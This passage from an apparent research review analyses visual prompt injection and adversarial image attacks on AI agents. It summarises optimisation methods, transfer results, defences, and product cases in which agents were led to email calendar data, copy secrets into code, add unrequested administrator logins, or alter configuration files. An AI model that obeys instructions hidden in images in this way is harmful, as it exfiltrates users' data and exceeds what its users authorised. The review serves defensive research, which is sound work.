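In control tests by Liu and colleagues, random patches didn't reliably produce the attacker's text and harmless pictures of the same size didn't trigger the attack, so the effect came from the computed pattern rather than the presence of an odd image. They also tested a working patch at nine positions in a grid. It produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials at the position it was trained for, but in none of the 96 trials across the eight surrounding positions.

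The likely reason is that a vision-language model cuts a picture into small tiles and turns each tile into numbers. If the patch shifts slightly, each tile holds a different piece of it and no longer produces the numbers the attacker intended. The attacker had optimised the patch for only one position on each page design, so nothing in that process favoured a pattern that also works in other positions.

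This is a serious limit because the layout of web pages keeps changing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, searched for "Apple" twice on the Chinese shopping site JD.com and found the same product in different places with different neighbours. They rebuilt the method of Aichberger and colleagues and tested it on simulated pages where the altered image moved about. Its average success rate ranged from 5.8% to 11.1% across four open models, compared with 16.6% to 50.1% for their own attack, Chameleon. They had optimised Chameleon on a large number of automatically generated pages. When they used 100 hand-collected screenshots instead, its average success rate on one model fell from 32.6% to 16.7%.

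The exact figures call for some caution because this retest used different models and a different malicious goal from the original, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. But the placement control in AgentHijack points to the same conclusion.

Han and colleagues designed their attack, WebMirage (October 2026), around the problem. Their imagined attacker sells a product, rents out a room or offers tuition on a large website, and wants agents to click on that listing instead of a competitor's. The attacker controls only the listing's picture. During optimisation, the researchers' software keeps rebuilding the page. It puts the picture in any of the places where a similar listing could appear, fills the other places with different competitors' pictures, and renumbers the list of elements that the agent chooses from. In the notation used above, and leaving out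 the parser's boxes, the goal is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(p_k,\ q(s_{k,z}+\delta_k)),\ y_k\big)\Big]$$

where $k$ is the picture's place on the page, $z$ the set of neighbouring pictures, $s_{k,z}$ the resulting screenshot, $\delta_k$ the same change moved to place $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over many combinations.

The target command $y_k$ depends on the listing's number on the page, $k$. The model should write a command to click on 3 if the listing is number 3, and on 7 if it is number 7. A patch that always produced "click on 3" would select a competitor as soon as the listing's number changed. AgentHijack used one position per page design and one fixed command for each goal, so its patches were not trained to work in different positions or to produce different commands.

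WebMirage also used a shorter target. An agent's software discards most of the model's output, including its reasoning, and keeps little more than an action and a label. Han and colleagues traced each agent's code to find which parts it keeps and optimised only for those, which cut the average target from 88.0 tokens to 9.5. Average success was 91.9% with the short target, compared with 70.4% when the target was the full output.

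The attacker's goal was also easier. The agent was already going to click on one of several suitable listings, and the attack only had to change which one. Getting an agent to open a terminal and type a damaging command is much harder. The gap between 91.9% and AgentHijack's 20.3% therefore reflects the easier goal as well as the better method.

### What the 91.9% measures

Han and colleagues counted a success only when the browser clicked on the attacker's listing, so they measured the attack from end to end, though the effect was modest. They used 2,250 tasks, of which 1,710 were on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com, and 540 were on a test shopping site. They kept only tasks that the agent had completed correctly without the attack by choosing a listing other than the attacker's. This ensures that every success is a real change of behaviour, but it also means that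 the success rate applies only to tasks the agent can already do.

The 91.9% success rate is an average across four agent set-ups, which ranged from 85.4% to 96.2%. The team measured it on page arrangements they had used during optimisation. On new arrangements, success fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points for home services, where the pictures were often smaller and success was lower to begin with. A stricter test on 420 shopping tasks changed both the picture's position and the items around it, and average success was still 80.0% after three shifts in position.

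This tolerance was tested only by moving the picture between places of similar size meant for the same kind of listing, with the rest of the page unchanged. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time on average when the picture filled 10% of the screen, but 62.8% when it filled 2%. Product thumbnails in a crowded grid can easily be that small.

The researchers also followed tasks through to the end with SeeAct, one of the agents. It clicked on the attacker's listing in 90.0% of cases and went on to the final outcome, such as a purchase or booking, in 86.9%. Most of the later failures came from login pages, pop-ups and pages that didn't load, and only about a tenth came from the agent straying from the task. The team reported that the websites' databases didn't change, so presumably nobody placed real orders.

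The choice of models is the weakest part of the evidence. The study tested six open-weight models: LLaVA-v1.5, LLaVA-v1.6, MiniCPM-o, Phi-3-Vision, Qwen2-VL and CogVLM. Most were two to three years old when it appeared, and all are far behind the models that run leading agents in late 2026. AgentHijack tested newer models, including two from the Qwen3.5 family, but they were small. Neither study shows how a large current model would respond to an altered image, even one made by an attacker who had the model's weights.

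Han and colleagues also rescored three earlier attacks by the same standard. Chameleon did best, averaging at most 17.4%. An attack that planted written instructions in a page's text scored between 4.8% and 9.6%. The third attack, from *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), altered an image so that its description misled the agent, and scored between 8.9% and 15.6%.

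These scores suggest that success against a model's output may not carry over to the browser, but they don't measure how well the older attacks perform at their own tasks. Chameleon was originally meant to make the agent open a fixed web address, which is the same text wherever the image appears. Han and colleagues changed this to clicking on a fixed number, which stops being right when the page is renumbered. They also halved the size of the pixel changes that Zhang and colleagues had allowed. On LLaVA-1.5, a model in both studies, Zhang and colleagues had reported an average score of 50.1%, while the adapted version scored no more than 19.8% on any type of website, even with familiar page arrangements.

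### Do countermeasures stop it?

Han and colleagues tried several defences against WebMirage. Some alter every product image before the agent processes it, and others check the page or the agent's proposed action.

| Countermeasure | Ordinary tasks still done correctly | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, up to 8 of 255 levels | 90.2% | 81.4% |
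| Random noise, up to 16 of 255 levels | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| WebSentinel, which looks for injected text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Comparison with independent image captions | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard, which rates the risk of an action | 100.0% | 91.9% |

The last three did little because they check for signs that this attack doesn't leave. The page contains no injected text, and shopping agents normally click on products. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers require confirmation before an agent runs terminal commands, which would probably stop most of the AgentHijack attacks. A confirmation step would help less here unless the user checked the basket closely.

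Noise gave very different results in the two studies that tested it. When Zhang and colleagues added noise of up to 8 levels to images on a simulated social media site, Chameleon's success against LLaVA-1.5 fell from 60.75% to 11.84%. The same amount of noise barely reduced WebMirage's success, although WebMirage used smaller pixel changes. A defence that works against one perturbation may therefore not work against another. The figures in the table may also overstate how well the defences work, because an attacker who knew that a website compressed its images could include the compression in the optimisation.

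In one countermeasure to WebMirage's method, the researchers replaced the short labels on page elements with random codes that changed at every step, so that no fixed image could be optimised to produce the right code. This cut the attack's success on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also cut the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 15.9%, because these models couldn't handle the codes. Newer models might handle them better, and it would be worth testing whether the countermeasure still works when they do.

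### What "real-world" means in these papers

Aichberger and colleagues put their malicious image patches into their own test screenshots. Their picture of an altered wallpaper and post illustrates where an attacker might place the patches. A security analyst would take its caption, "Malicious Image Patches (MIPs) in the Wild", to mean that someone had found the images in circulation, but machine-learning researchers use "in the wild" more loosely, for conditions less tidy than a standard test. *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* (Aichberger, 2025), an earlier version of the work, appeared at a workshop called FM-Wild, short for "foundation models in the wild".

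The word "real" is just as ambiguous. Liu and colleagues wrote that they evaluated patches in "real environments". The agents copied or deleted actual files on working computers, but the computers were isolated virtual machines, the files were made up for the purpose, and the web pages were the researchers' own or a local copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Wu and colleagues called VisualWebArena "a real environment for web-based agents", while Han and colleagues describe the same test environment as a sandbox. Zhang and colleagues criticised earlier work, with some justification, for a lack of realism, but then tested their own attack on generated pages and on a static copy of a music site with its network connection blocked.

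WebMirage came closest to ordinary conditions, because the agents visited the real Amazon and Airbnb sites. The researchers' browser replaced one image with an altered version after receiving the page, so the altered image was never on the site and no other visitor could come across it. This was the responsible way to run the experiment, but it skipped a step that a real attacker would face, because websites commonly resize and compress uploaded images. The JPEG test, where success fell to 75.2%, covers only part of that processing.

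All three studies belong on the first step of the ladder, laboratory demonstration. WebMirage used public websites, but its attack was meant to fool agents that the researchers had assembled themselves from research software and downloadable models, so it doesn't reach the second step, demonstration on a product.

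## Can an attacker succeed without access to the agent's model?

The perturbations in the main laboratory experiments worked because the researchers had the target model's weights. The most widely used agents run on closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights private. Without the weights, an attacker can only send a picture and read the reply, which gives very little information about which pixels to change. Unless attackers can get around this, computed perturbations are a threat almost exclusively to people who run agents on open-weight models.

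An attacker could compute the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the agent's model, or put readable words in the picture and improve them by trial and error. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tried both methods to make three closed models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) call a software tool of the attacker's choice. Computed images succeeded in at most 10% of tasks, and usually in none. Written words succeeded in 47% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and Claude, and in 85% on Gemini.

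### Perturbations mostly stay within a model family

Aichberger and colleagues made a wallpaper patch for three Llama models, but it failed on a fourth. The fourth was the base version of a 90-billion-parameter model whose instruction-tuned version (the same model with extra training in following requests) was among the three. The patch made the attacker's text slightly more likely on the fourth model, but not enough for the model to produce it.

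Han and colleagues got much better transfer between related models with WebMirage, their attack on shopping and booking agents. They computed images on one model and tested them, unchanged, on others.

| Image computed on | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
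| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% |

In the first six pairs, the two models share much of their design. In the last four, they come from different families, and the attack succeeded less than a quarter of the time in each pair. The images made the attacker's command more likely on every model, but across families this rarely changed what the agent clicked on. All the models in the table have open weights.

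Differences in the attackers' goals probably explain much of why an image can still work after an upgrade from Phi-3 to Phi-3.5 but not between two versions of Llama. The wallpaper patch had to produce a 33-token program exactly. Even if the fourth Llama model had given each correct token a 90% chance, the whole program would have appeared only about 3% of the time ($0.9^{33}\approx 0.03$). WebMirage only had to change which listing a short click command named.

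If a company trains an open-weight model further and keeps the result private, an attacker could still compute an image on the public original. That image would probably work against the private model for a modest goal, such as steering a purchase.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models to study jailbreak images, which make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. The images always worked on the models they were computed for but had little or no effect on others, even when two models shared the same image-processing component or language model. Computing one image on eight different models at once didn't help it work on others either.

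In this study, images transferred only partially, and only between near-copies of a model. One test used several copies of the same untrained combination of parts, some of which received extra training data. An image computed on the first copy raised a score for harmful and useful answers on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first copy. In another test, further training weakened the effect. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40% with the image and about 30% without an attack. Routine retraining might therefore disable some images already in circulation, although Han and colleagues' images kept working after several version upgrades.

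However, when Schaeffer and colleagues computed an image on eight near-copies of a target model, it usually worked on the target almost as well as an image computed on the target itself. An attacker's chances against a closed model therefore depend a lot on how similar a model they can get. Some companies, such as Google with Gemma and Gemini, release open-weight models alongside their closed ones. It would be worth testing whether images computed on the open models work on the closed ones.

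*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests why image jailbreaks transfer so poorly between models. It describes text jailbreaks that transferred between models from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues mainly used, where image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. All these models take the same kind of text as input. Images reach the language model only after other components convert the pixels into internal numbers, which mean different things in different models. On this view, perturbing an image is more like tampering with one model's internal state than giving it a message.

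### What perturbations can do to closed models

Perturbations have improved since 2024, and some now affect closed models. Mostly they change how a model describes a picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, start from a target picture instead of a target text. They alter the original until several open image encoders, the components that turn pixels into numbers, give nearly the same output for it as for the target. In simplified form, they solve

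$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_m D_m\big(e_m(x+\delta),\ e_m(t)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $t$ the target picture, $e_m$ one of the encoders and $D_m$ a measure of how far apart its two outputs are. The method depends on closed models' encoders having learned similar features, which seems plausible for common objects.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary web interfaces of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies' models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The examples were selected, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

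A wrong description could mislead an agent that chooses products by their photographs, but it gives the attacker much less control than a command would. Making a model mistake a panda for a dog doesn't give the attacker a way to make it forward an email.

Jailbreak images have also transferred to some closed models. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that images computed on the open model Qwen-VL succeeded on average 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rates varied between sets of questions, from 11.4% to 58.7% on Gemini, and all three closed models date from 2024. Jailbreaking a model is also easier than hijacking an agent, because the user is already asking for the harmful answer and many different replies count as a success.

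Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* that their attack, CrossMPI, succeeded 66.36% of the time "in the black-box setting". They computed images on one open model and tried them on another, so they needed no queries to the target. But they tested it on only six models, all open, and five of these date from 2023 and share many image-processing parts. On the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, success ranged from 12.75% to 29.41%, even with images computed on its predecessor. The 66.36% average also uses the best source model for each target, which a real attacker might not know in advance.

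CrossMPI's measure of success is also lenient. The user asks a question about a photograph, and the attack succeeds if the model answers as if the user had asked a different question, such as which animal is in the picture, and gives the attacker's answer, such as "cat". This is hard to distinguish from a model mistaking the photograph for one of a cat. In one test on Qwen2.5-VL, an older method that only made the image resemble the target picture scored 56.36%, while CrossMPI scored 29.41%.

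Yang and colleagues, who didn't test an agent, allowed pixels to change by around 16 of 255 levels, and slightly more in important parts of the picture. They didn't ask people whether they could see the changes. On a standard measure of similarity, where 100 means identical, their images scored 71 to 73, so someone comparing the two versions closely might well notice a difference. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate on one set of everyday photographs from at least 90% to between 5.9% and 12.8%.

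Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of perturbations on closed models, counting an attack as successful only if the agent made the exact tool call the attacker wanted. In their test, the image attack of Wu and colleagues never succeeded. CoTTA, a newer method, succeeded in 10% of tasks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Chen and colleagues then built a stronger attack, computing each image on three recent open models together and putting no limit on how much the pixels could change, but it still failed in every task.

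In that last result, removing the limit on visibility didn't make the attack transfer successfully, although poor transfer is commonly explained by attackers' need to keep their images inconspicuous. There probably is a trade-off between stealth and transfer. *MIRAGE* (2026), which presents an attack designed for stealth, describes one and calls its own transfer "inherently limited". However, the three open models were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters each, and Chen and colleagues had little reason to perfect a method they were using as a comparison for their own.

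The Oxford team behind the wallpaper patch takes a similar view. Alasdair Paren, one of the study's researchers, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems* that poor transfer makes adversarial image attacks "largely infeasible against closed frontier systems for now". This deserves weight because researchers don't often play down an attack they helped to invent, although it also explains why the team wanted a grant to study the problem. Paren's colleagues Adel Bibi and Philip Torr lead the project, which Coefficient Giving is funding until June 2027. Much of the money will buy access to closed models for testing.

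The project aims to find out whether attacks transfer poorly because today's methods are weak or for a more fundamental reason. A single reliable attack on several closed models would show that the weakness is in the methods. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a better method might still exist. One reason to expect lasting difficulty is that an agent's command can be many tokens long, and every token has to be right. But WebMirage shows that some commands useful to an attacker are short, so this obstacle protects less against some goals than others.

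### Writing the words into the picture

Chen and colleagues' own attack adds a line of text to the top of an image. Earlier attacks of this kind were meant to get the model to do a different task. This one supplies wording for the start of the model's reply, so the model can follow the line and still answer the user. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions about scanned documents. The model also had access to a tool and was told to use it only if the user's request required it. A trial succeeded only if the model issued a real call to the right tool with exactly the attacker's arguments.

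In a separate test, the model's standing instructions contained invented personal details and an order to keep them secret. The attack succeeded if a chosen detail appeared in the reply.

| Model | Private detail revealed | Exact tool call, first attempt | Exact tool call, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 32% | 85% |
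| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 29% | 85% |

The first three models are closed and the others are open. The results for private details are less alarming than they look, because in this test the detail appeared in a reply to the user. An attacker would still need some way to read that reply, such as being in the same group chat.

Most of the improvement on Claude and GPT-5.5 came from the search. In each round, a second language model wrote 32 versions of the line, the researchers' software tried them all on the target, and the best one became the starting point for the next round. The researchers allowed up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries, for each task. The median successful search took 17 rounds (more than 500 queries) on Claude, 12 on GPT-5.5, and only one on Gemini.

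The percentages after the search are the share of tasks for which it found a working image, not how often that image would work if an agent saw it once. The search also used the user's actual question and document, which an attacker would rarely have. When the researchers tried successful lines on other documents with other questions, the tool-call rate was 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini.

They also used lines developed on Claude, without further search, on the other two closed models. GPT-5.5 made the attacker's tool call in 20% of tasks and Gemini in 39%. No computed image in the same study transferred nearly as well. Because the lines transfer, an attacker need not send hundreds of suspicious images to the company whose model they want to attack.

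Attacks that use visible text on web pages also transfer well between models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes pages with pop-ups developed against agents running on one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Selected pages succeeded 83.9% to 94.7% of the time against agents running on two models from other developers, compared with 96.6% to 98.3% on the original model. The selection probably inflated these figures, but they are still much higher than the 4.5% to 23.8% that WebMirage achieved across model families.

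### Would anyone notice the text?

In their main tests, Chen and colleagues gave the added line strong contrast, so anyone who looked at the top of the document would see it. They then faded it in steps towards the page colour. On Claude, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to zero well before the faintest setting. On GPT-5.5, it fell gradually and reached zero at the faintest setting. Fading made little difference on Gemini, where the success rate was 85% at full contrast and 77% at the faintest setting.

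The pattern was similar when the letters were only 8 pixels high, with the attack succeeding in 76% of tasks on Gemini, 7% on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5. The researchers didn't test whether people overlooked the faint or tiny versions, and they varied size and contrast separately. Still, the Gemini results are the closest any of these studies came to making a leading closed model issue a harmful command with a hidden image.

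The tests leave it uncertain how well this would work on an agent that takes screenshots. The researchers supplied each image in the user's message, but many agents receive screenshots as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than a user's message, so Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker there. Resizing also weakened the attack. When the researchers halved an image's resolution and enlarged it again, success fell from 47% to 4% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 25% on Claude and from 85% to 57% on Gemini. An attacker who expected the resizing could probably regain some of that success, for instance with larger lettering, but this would be easier to see.

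Zhao and colleagues tried to make text that stays hidden at full size but becomes legible when software shrinks the image. They generated scenes with busy textures, such as woven cloth, leaves or reptile scales, and made the lettering part of the texture. They used the open model Qwen2.5-VL to select training examples for the image generator and fixed all 300 test images before showing any to the target models, so the attack needed no trial queries.

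These images transferred well. When their width was reduced eightfold, the rate at which models reported the hidden words ranged from 54.33% for Gemini-3-Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. This test did not measure whether the models obeyed the words. When agents encountered the images on a web page, GPT-4o took a relevant action in 11 of 300 cases, against 5 for comparison images. The gap for Gemini-3-Flash was about as small, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

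### The attack on OpenClaw

Chen and colleagues also tested their method on OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to Discord, a group-chat service. They first simulated an outsider in a chat channel sending the agent a message and an image. The aim was to make the agent overwrite one of its configuration files without posting anything that might alert people in the channel.

OpenClaw surrounds messages from outsiders with warnings that the model should not follow instructions in them. With text alone, and up to 1,600 attempts per task, the attack succeeded in 32% of tasks when the agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none when it ran on GPT-5.5. With a deceptive message and an image together, it succeeded in 100% of tasks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% on GPT-5.5. OpenClaw loads certain files as trusted instructions every time it starts, so a permission that an attacker adds to them stays in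 force until someone finds and removes it.

The team then sent one such image and one message to a real OpenClaw agent, presumably their own, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed the file and, after a follow-up message, downloaded and ran a malicious script. This is a demonstration on a product, the second step of the ladder, but it is a single case with no measured success rate.

It doesn't show that a hidden image can do the same. The image contained written text, the researchers didn't claim that people in the channel would miss it, and the accompanying message helped the attack succeed. This may not reassure the owner of an agent that runs unattended, since an attacker doesn't need to hide the text if nobody is watching, and could delete both messages afterwards.

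### Do the findings conflict?

The Oxford statement is compatible with the success of written text because they concern different kinds of attack. Paren was talking about perturbations, and Chen and colleagues' failed attempts to transfer them support his view. Their successful attack used words, which can reach closed models because any capable vision-language model can read them. People can read them too, which makes the attack harder to hide.

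An attacker who wants to hijack a closed model with a hidden image therefore has to find text that the model will read and obey but the user will overlook. Judging by the fading test, that was hard on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and may have been fairly easy on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This difference between models matters more than the average success rate. It could grow or shrink with each new release, because better vision would help a model read faint text, while better training would make it less likely to obey.

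## Have researchers made hidden images work against products on the market?

Researchers have successfully attacked products on the market by hiding words in pictures. Since August 2025, they have used this method to send calendar data to an outsider through Google's Gemini CLI, inject instructions into Perplexity's Comet browser, and make models from OpenAI and Anthropic add an administrator login that a developer hadn't asked for. None of these attacks used an adversarial perturbation, as one would expect, because perturbations transfer badly to closed models.

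### Calendar data sent out through Gemini CLI

Trail of Bits connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links apps such as calendars and email, so that the model could use those apps. The user then uploaded a picture that looked harmless. When the software shrank it, written instructions appeared in the smaller copy, and the model followed them by using Zapier to email Google Calendar data to the attacker. Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user couldn't see the copy the model received.

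The agent did not ask for confirmation because the default configuration of Zapier's connector marks it as trusted in Gemini CLI's settings file, which makes the agent approve every Zapier call automatically. People who had never connected Zapier were not exposed to this particular theft, but anyone who had connected it and accepted the standard configuration, as users ordinarily do, was exposed.

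In bicubic resizing, a common way of shrinking pictures, each new pixel is a weighted sum of 16 old ones. Let $W$ stand for all those weights, $x$ for the original picture and $t$ for the small picture that the attacker wants the model to receive. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|W(x+\delta)-t\|^2$$

while keeping the large picture ordinary to look at. A large picture has many more pixels than its small copy, so many different changes produce nearly the same result, and the attacker can choose one that people are unlikely to notice. Trail of Bits hid its changes in large dark areas, so some pictures suit the method better than others.

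Trail of Bits got the attack to work on five targets besides Gemini CLI: the Gemini website, Google's programming interface for Gemini, Vertex AI Studio (a Google tool for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's agent. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large picture while the model received the small one, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image. The abstract of the firm's later talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference mentions unauthorised use of tools on several of these products. But its written account describes stolen data only for Gemini CLI, so the evidence of harm is weaker for the rest.

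Trail of Bits sells security research and advice, so it benefits from the publicity a striking demonstration brings. But it also released Anamorpher, a free program that generates such pictures, so sceptics can test the claim themselves. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that earlier researchers had used image scaling attacks against older computer-vision systems.

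Zhao and colleagues later tested images of this kind on commercial models but didn't try to repeat the calendar theft. Their 300 test images combined 30 instructions with 10 kinds of scene, so they tested fewer than 300 distinct attacks.

Trail of Bits did not report a reply from Google or a fix. It recommended that developers stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead, or at least show users exactly what the model receives. It considered the strongest defence to be a broader rule that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

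SC Media reported that in June 2025 the security company Tracebit found a different flaw in the same agent, Gemini CLI, that let attackers steal data with text instructions, and that Google fixed it four weeks later. Google said that its security model for the agent centred on sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to a sealed-off part of the computer, and that users who went without it saw a persistent red warning. Tracebit noted that "no sandbox" was the default. A sandbox probably wouldn't have stopped the calendar theft, because the data left through a service that the user had authorised.

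### Faint text in a Comet screenshot

Comet's assistant lets people take a screenshot of a web page and ask a question about it. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the browser company Brave, demonstrated an attack that required the user to do only that. The page contained an image with instructions in pale blue on a yellow background, and the assistant treated them as commands to use its browser tools. The researchers mentioned no unusual setting or extra permission.

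The potential damage is large because this kind of assistant acts with the user's logins. Chaikin and Sahib warned that an attacker could reach email, bank accounts, company systems and cloud storage. They published a demonstration but no success rate or number of attempts, so readers cannot tell how often the attack worked.

They also couldn't tell how Comet read the text, because its code isn't public. They suspected that text-recognition software extracted the words and passed them to the model along with the user's question. If so, the attack is weak evidence of how well the model itself reads faint lettering, and Perplexity could have blocked it by changing how Comet handles extracted text. If the model read the pixels directly, a fix would be harder.

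Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025, gave notice the next day that it would publish, and published on 21 October without reporting a fix. Twenty days is a short time to repair this kind of weakness, though Brave did withhold details of a flaw in another browser, Opera Neon, when asked to.

Brave competes with Perplexity, so it had an obvious reason to make its rival look careless. In the same article, it promised a future post on how it would bring agentic browsing to its 100 million users more securely. But Brave named the product, the dates and the method, which gave Perplexity specific claims to dispute. Chaikin and Sahib also described the problem as a hard one that affects every browser of this type, which does little to promote Brave's own.

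### InkJect and the unwanted administrator

In July 2026, the AI security company DeepKeep announced an attack it called InkJect. The attacker puts an image containing instructions in a public code repository, where a project's files are stored online. The user never has to open the image. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) described a test in which a developer referred a model to such a repository and asked it to add a basic information page to a website. The model also added a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the site. The developer got no sign that the model had done anything beyond adding the page.

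DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 with two kinds of image. The first had white or nearly white text on a white background (in practice the text must have been at least slightly off-white). The second had skewed or distorted text, which defeats security scanners that rely on text recognition. A person might well be able to read the distorted text, so only the first kind is clearly a hidden-image attack.

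The success rate is unclear. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reported that all four models carried out the instructions with both kinds of image, while Davison wrote that success rates varied between models. Both can be true if each model followed the instructions at least once and some did so more often than others. Neither account gives the number of trials, so a model on DeepKeep's list may have followed the instructions every time or only once in fifty attempts.

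DeepKeep also said that the models would have refused the same commands as ordinary text. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who wrote that text injections can succeed nearly every time, while earlier image attacks were much less effective against leading commercial models. The two were probably describing different kinds of text. Chen and colleagues were referring to text that attackers had refined against the target, while DeepKeep seems to have compared an image with a blunt written command of the kind models have learned to refuse. An image may therefore get past a safeguard that catches obvious text without being the better method for a determined attacker.

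DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack, but neither Davison nor Antipov reported a response or a fix. DeepKeep has more to gain than the other discoverers because it sells purpose-built AI security, and its chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, used the announcement to argue that businesses need it. InkJect has the weakest evidence of these cases, with no trial counts and no published reproduction.

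### One model, three coding tools

Both accounts of InkJect list the models DeepKeep tested but not the software around them. An attack disclosed the same month suggests this omission matters a great deal.

Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, disclosed the attack, Ghostcommit, on 11 July 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The attacker submits a pull request, a proposal to change a software project, containing an image and a file of coding conventions that refers to the image. If the project accepts the proposal and a developer later asks a coding agent to do a routine task, the agent reads the conventions, opens the image and follows its instructions to copy the project's passwords and access keys into the new code, disguised as a list of numbers. If the developer publishes that code, the attacker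 can decode the numbers.

The image showed its instructions in plain lettering, and one version included the words "malicious prompt injection". The instructions went unnoticed because nobody opened the file. CodeRabbit, a tool that reviews code with AI, ignored images by default, and human reviewers tend to skip them. The researchers also examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 busy public projects and found that 73% of those accepted had received no substantive review from a person or a program. An attacker who can rely on such inattention doesn't need to use faint text or carefully alter pixels.

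Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet followed the instructions in the image and wrote the secrets into the code in both Cursor and Google's Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model read the same conventions and refused, as did every other model the researchers tried there. A stronger model, Claude Opus, wrote out the secrets in Antigravity, then recognised the attack and deleted them before finishing.

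This comparison is more informative than any single successful attack because the model stayed the same while the software changed. The software controls which files the model receives, which of them it should trust and what it may do with them. A developer can therefore reduce the risk without waiting for a better model, and nobody can infer a product's safety from the name of its model.

Claude Code's perfect record comes from only one type of attack, and a search for better wording, like the one by Chen and colleagues, might have found an attack that worked. The product has also changed. In September 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic had recently made Claude Code's "auto mode" the default and was relying heavily on it to protect users from prompt injection.

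The researchers built a defence that checks images as well as code in pull requests. It blocked 79 of 80 attack variants and raised no false alarms on 30 legitimate pull requests. However, the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and an outsider might think of variants that they didn't.

Chen and colleagues published a more recent demonstration on a product, OpenClaw, in September 2026, but they didn't claim to have hidden the text in their image either.

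### Did anyone fix the problems?

None of the published accounts of these four attacks reports both that a vendor fixed the weakness and that someone then checked the fix.

| Discoverer | Interest in the claim | Told the vendor? | Released attack material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Sells security research and advice | Not stated | Yes, a program that makes the images |
| Brave | Makes a competing browser | Yes, 20 days before publication | No, only a description and a demonstration |
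| DeepKeep | Sells AI security products | Yes, date not given | None reported |
| ASSET Research Group | Academic credit, and its own defence tool | Yes, date not given | Yes, a proof of concept on GitHub |

Vendors may since have fixed these products without announcing it, by changing the image handling, retraining the model or tightening the permissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents but didn't publicise the flaws. Those attacks used text. In one, Claude ran commands planted in a code project, and its reply, which contained leaked credentials, appeared as a public comment.

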